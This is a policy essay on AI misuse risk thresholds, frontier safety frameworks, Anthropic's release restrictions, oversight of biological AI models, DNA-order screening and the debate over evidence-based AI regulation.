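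Like the funders' rules on pathogen research, a pure capability threshold doesn't cover how likely anyone is to want to cause harm. It covers only what a model could help someone do. One defence is that developers can test a model more easily than they can study terrorists. It is weaker for hosted models, because the company can see what people ask for. Evidence of repeated attempts at misuse, or of no attempts, should count in decisions about a model's safeguards.

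The frameworks are also vague about how much risk is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

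These scores are partly subjective, and they measure written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. Aviation also had decades of accidents to learn from. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's newness doesn't fully explain the low scores.

Anterola and colleagues would base misuse thresholds on expected harm. They would add up the extra harm from each type of attack, then multiply the total by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for access through a public service, less than 1 for restricted access, and can be more than 1 for open weights. This method can account for Tse and colleagues' argument for lower thresholds, but the multipliers are so far only illustrative guesses.

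Even a small increase in cybercrime could cross such a threshold. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that increased this by 0.2% would cause an extra $1 billion of harm a year. Laws in California and New York use $1 billion as one of their criteria for catastrophic harm, but California's applies to a single incident. A threshold based on the annual total could be far stricter than California's law, because it would also count losses spread over millions of small frauds.

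For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any numerical estimate. Expected harm is therefore easier to estimate for everyday crimes than for the rare disasters that worry people most. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that specialists haven't agreed on how best to model AI risks. Methods from the nuclear industry rely on engineers to list in advance most of the ways a system could fail, which is much harder for a model that people can use for almost anything.

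The proposal still has some use despite these problems. If a company had to publish its estimate for each type of attack, outsiders could see whether it disagreed with its rivals about the model, the attackers or the defences, which they can't learn from the word "severe".

### When a developer can't rule it out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than it had used for any earlier model, although it had "not yet determined" that the model needed them. Its policy required the protections unless it had established that the model was far enough below a capability threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the worry was a model that could help a novice terrorist make a much more destructive weapon. He said Anthropic wasn't claiming that Opus 4 could do this, but "it's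 close enough that we can't rule it out".

Without the word "close", this argument would rest on mere possibility and would apply even to a spreadsheet program, since nobody can be certain that one will never help a terrorist. Anthropic had some reason to think the threshold was close, because it had decided that its previous model didn't need the protections but had warned that the next ones might.

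The protections were also fairly mild. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes filters that blocked a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 measures to prevent theft of the model's weights. Almost everyone could still use the model, though the filters sometimes blocked legitimate questions and made it somewhat more expensive to run.

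Suppose, with invented figures, that a model saves 200 lives a year. Filters would reduce this by two, and withholding the model would lose all 200. If the model is dangerous, either measure would save 2,000 lives on balance. Let q be the chance that it is dangerous. Filters are better than doing nothing if

$$2{,}000\,q > 2\,(1-q), \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.1\%.$$

Withholding the model is better than an unrestricted release only if q, the chance of danger, is above about 9%. A developer who thinks that chance is 1% should therefore add the filters and release the model. That option isn't available for open-weight models, because users can remove the filters. Restricting an open model because "we can't rule it out" would often mean not releasing it at all, so that standard is much more demanding for open models.

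The standard also becomes harder to satisfy as models improve. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. That is a sensible response to a test that no longer gives clear results, provided the report can lead to a restriction.

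Anthropic rewrote its whole policy later that month. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the original version committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The new version recommends that every leading developer make "a strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophic misuse significantly more likely. This puts the burden of proof on developers, as the strong precautionary principle does. But Anthropic no longer promises to meet all of its industry recommendations if its competitors don't.

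Anthropic's reason for the change is that the world may become more dangerous if careful developers stop while careless ones continue. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the change broke promises that many people had relied on. Both points seem right. A pause by one company may achieve little, but every company can say this about itself, so an outsider needs to check whether it is true in a given case. Anthropic itself suggests that third parties should judge whether developers' arguments are good enough.

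### A null result and a leap

Two findings from early 2026 seem to conflict. In February, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. In April, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

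The trial is valuable because it measured what people achieved in a laboratory, while most estimates of biological risk rely on how well models answer questions. It is good evidence that the models of that time didn't turn typical novices into competent biologists. It also suggests that Anthropic's fear about novices in May 2025 was probably premature, though Anthropic had claimed only that it couldn't rule out the danger.

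However, a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a real effect. Suppose half of the 153 people had AI help and one in ten of the others completed the tasks. If the help doubled that rate, a trial this size would detect the effect only about 40% of the time. A doubling could matter a great deal if many people were trying to cause harm. The result is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who might get more from the same model because they know what to ask and can spot its mistakes.

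The trial's greatest limitation is that the models it tested are now old. Developers had released newer ones by the time the results appeared, and they have released many more since. We can't tell from the trial whether Claude Opus 5.5 would help a novice. Somebody would have to repeat it with that model, and laboratory trials take much longer than the time between model releases.

The evidence on Mythos Preview shows what the model can do, not what people did with it. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, which put it about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether the model was much better in practice at finding flaws. An attacker needs to do both, so the danger may have increased by less than the jump in exploitation suggests,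 except for known flaws that haven't been repaired.

This doesn't mean that models have made a similar leap in biology. A model can try to break into a test computer thousands of times and learn immediately whether it has succeeded, while biological work involves materials, equipment and manual skill. But Mythos Preview shows that an ability can improve faster than the trend predicts, which weakens any argument that the next model will be safe because the last one was. Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 assessment of security flaws depended on no dramatic change of this kind occurring.

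The restriction on models of this class was also brief. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. If Epoch AI's trend is right, other developers could expect to reach the same ability within months anyway. Giving defenders a head start was therefore a better use of the time than keeping the model secret. Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking when it imposed the restriction, and its staff acted on their own judgement. That worked here, but it gives outsiders no way to predict what the company will do next time.

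Developers should give each safety finding an expiry date. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever a model's training, tools or release method materially changes. In biology, where a full trial may take too long, quicker tests could at least indicate when an old result no longer applies. Such tests have limits too. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests of this kind would give advance warning of a sudden leap.

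### Models that learn from biological data

Some AI models learn from genetic sequences, protein structures and other biological data instead of ordinary text. They can help scientists design antibodies or predict how a virus will evolve, and some of the same predictions could help someone make a virus more dangerous. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,100 such models, fewer than 1.5% of which had any safeguards against misuse. Many of the developers are academics, who often release the weights and have little money for safety testing.

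Hanke and colleagues, who include Thomas Inglesby, therefore want a review before anyone trains the riskiest models. A model would need review if people can reasonably expect it to have a "capability of concern", such as predicting how a virus could evade immunity, or if the developer plans to use data that specialists have classified as sensitive. Reviewers would score the likely risks and benefits, then recommend precautions, such as leaving out some data or giving access only to approved users. As a last resort, they would advise against building the model.

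Early review makes more sense for biological models than for general chatbots. Scientists often build a biological model for one purpose, so they know at the start what it should be able to do, whereas a chatbot may acquire a dangerous ability that nobody intended. An early review can also recommend leaving out some of the data, which is easy before training but can't be done once the model is trained.

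The first trigger has the familiar weakness that experts interpret "reasonably anticipated" differently. The second is easier to apply, because a developer either plans to use the listed data or doesn't. But it measures danger only indirectly, and if a developer leaves the data out, someone can later restore part of the missing ability by training an open model further. Neither trigger depends on how likely misuse is. That is acceptable for starting a review, as long as reviewers consider the likelihood before they recommend anything severe. Hanke and colleagues also admit that researchers might avoid reporting their own projects, and that slow reviews could push work to places with weaker oversight.

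The US government chose a milder approach in July 2026. Its new policy on pathogen research doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign "entity of concern". The policy applies once someone proposes to make such an agent in a laboratory. A group of officials from several agencies will monitor how AI and biology develop together, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*.

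Many virologists would probably support a high threshold for restricting AI research. In *Virologist Opinions*, Walsh and Gronvall (2025) analysed interviews with 20 researchers, nearly all academic virologists. Almost none wanted to put any set of computer experiments off limits. Some argued that the real danger comes from laboratory work, which already has its own rules. Most of those asked said they would want laboratory evidence before believing that a model could design a new pathogen. The interviews took place in mid-2024, only 21 of the 84 people invited took part, and many participants expected their views to change.

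Monitoring is a reasonable policy for computational work that stays with responsible scientists, because laboratory rules will apply before they make anything. It offers little protection against an attacker who downloads a published model and ignores the rules. By the time officials notice a dangerous model, its weights may be on thousands of computers. A quick review of the few models that use the most sensitive data would close much of this gap without affecting most of the field.

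Governments can also act later, when someone orders synthetic DNA. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the signers of an open letter asking Congress to make companies screen these orders. Screening would not restrict research or models, and it could work even against someone who already had a model's weights. It isn't a complete solution, since Hanke and colleagues describe research in which biological models produced designs that screening software missed. The software's developers improved it, and the designs were not active enough in the laboratory, so both the size of the danger and the adequacy of the fix remain uncertain.

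### Should AI policy wait for evidence?

The choice between monitoring and early review was part of a 2025 argument about how much evidence governments need before they regulate AI. Walsh and Gronvall argue that people who rely only on a model's theoretical potential for misuse may overestimate how likely misuse is. They would look at how well models perform and how people use them. Because so much is uncertain, they think it may be better to monitor developments and decide how to make rules than to choose specific restrictions now. A badly designed rule could slow useful research without making anyone safer.

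In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accept that evidence is essential but argue that governments that demand too much of it will systematically neglect some risks. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They argue that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, for example by making developers document and report what they know.

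The comparison with tobacco is only partly fair. By the 1960s, scientists had strong evidence that smoking was killing people, while there is no comparable record of deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks. The stronger argument is that AI companies hold the evidence: the models, the test results and the records of use. If governments can't act until somebody proves a danger, a company has a reason not to look for one, or not to publish what it finds.

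Both sides can support policies that produce evidence about the risk. Bommasani and colleagues, who favour evidence-based policy, argued in *Science* in 2025 that policy should also help to generate evidence. Someone who doubts that AI makes attacks more likely can still support reporting rules and independent tests, because these would show whether the doubt is justified. They are also far less burdensome than a ban on releasing models. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do when a model may be released before the evidence arrives. If the model is hosted, its developer can usually add safeguards and keep looking for evidence after release. Releasing open weights cannot be reversed, so the case for a short delay to test the model first is much stronger.

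California has adopted part of this approach. Its law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The law gives outsiders more to examine, but it may also encourage companies to be vague, because a company that writes down a precise threshold is easier to fine than one that promises to prevent "severe" harm. A regulator could correct this by requiring every company to state in its framework how likely and how serious a harm it will accept.
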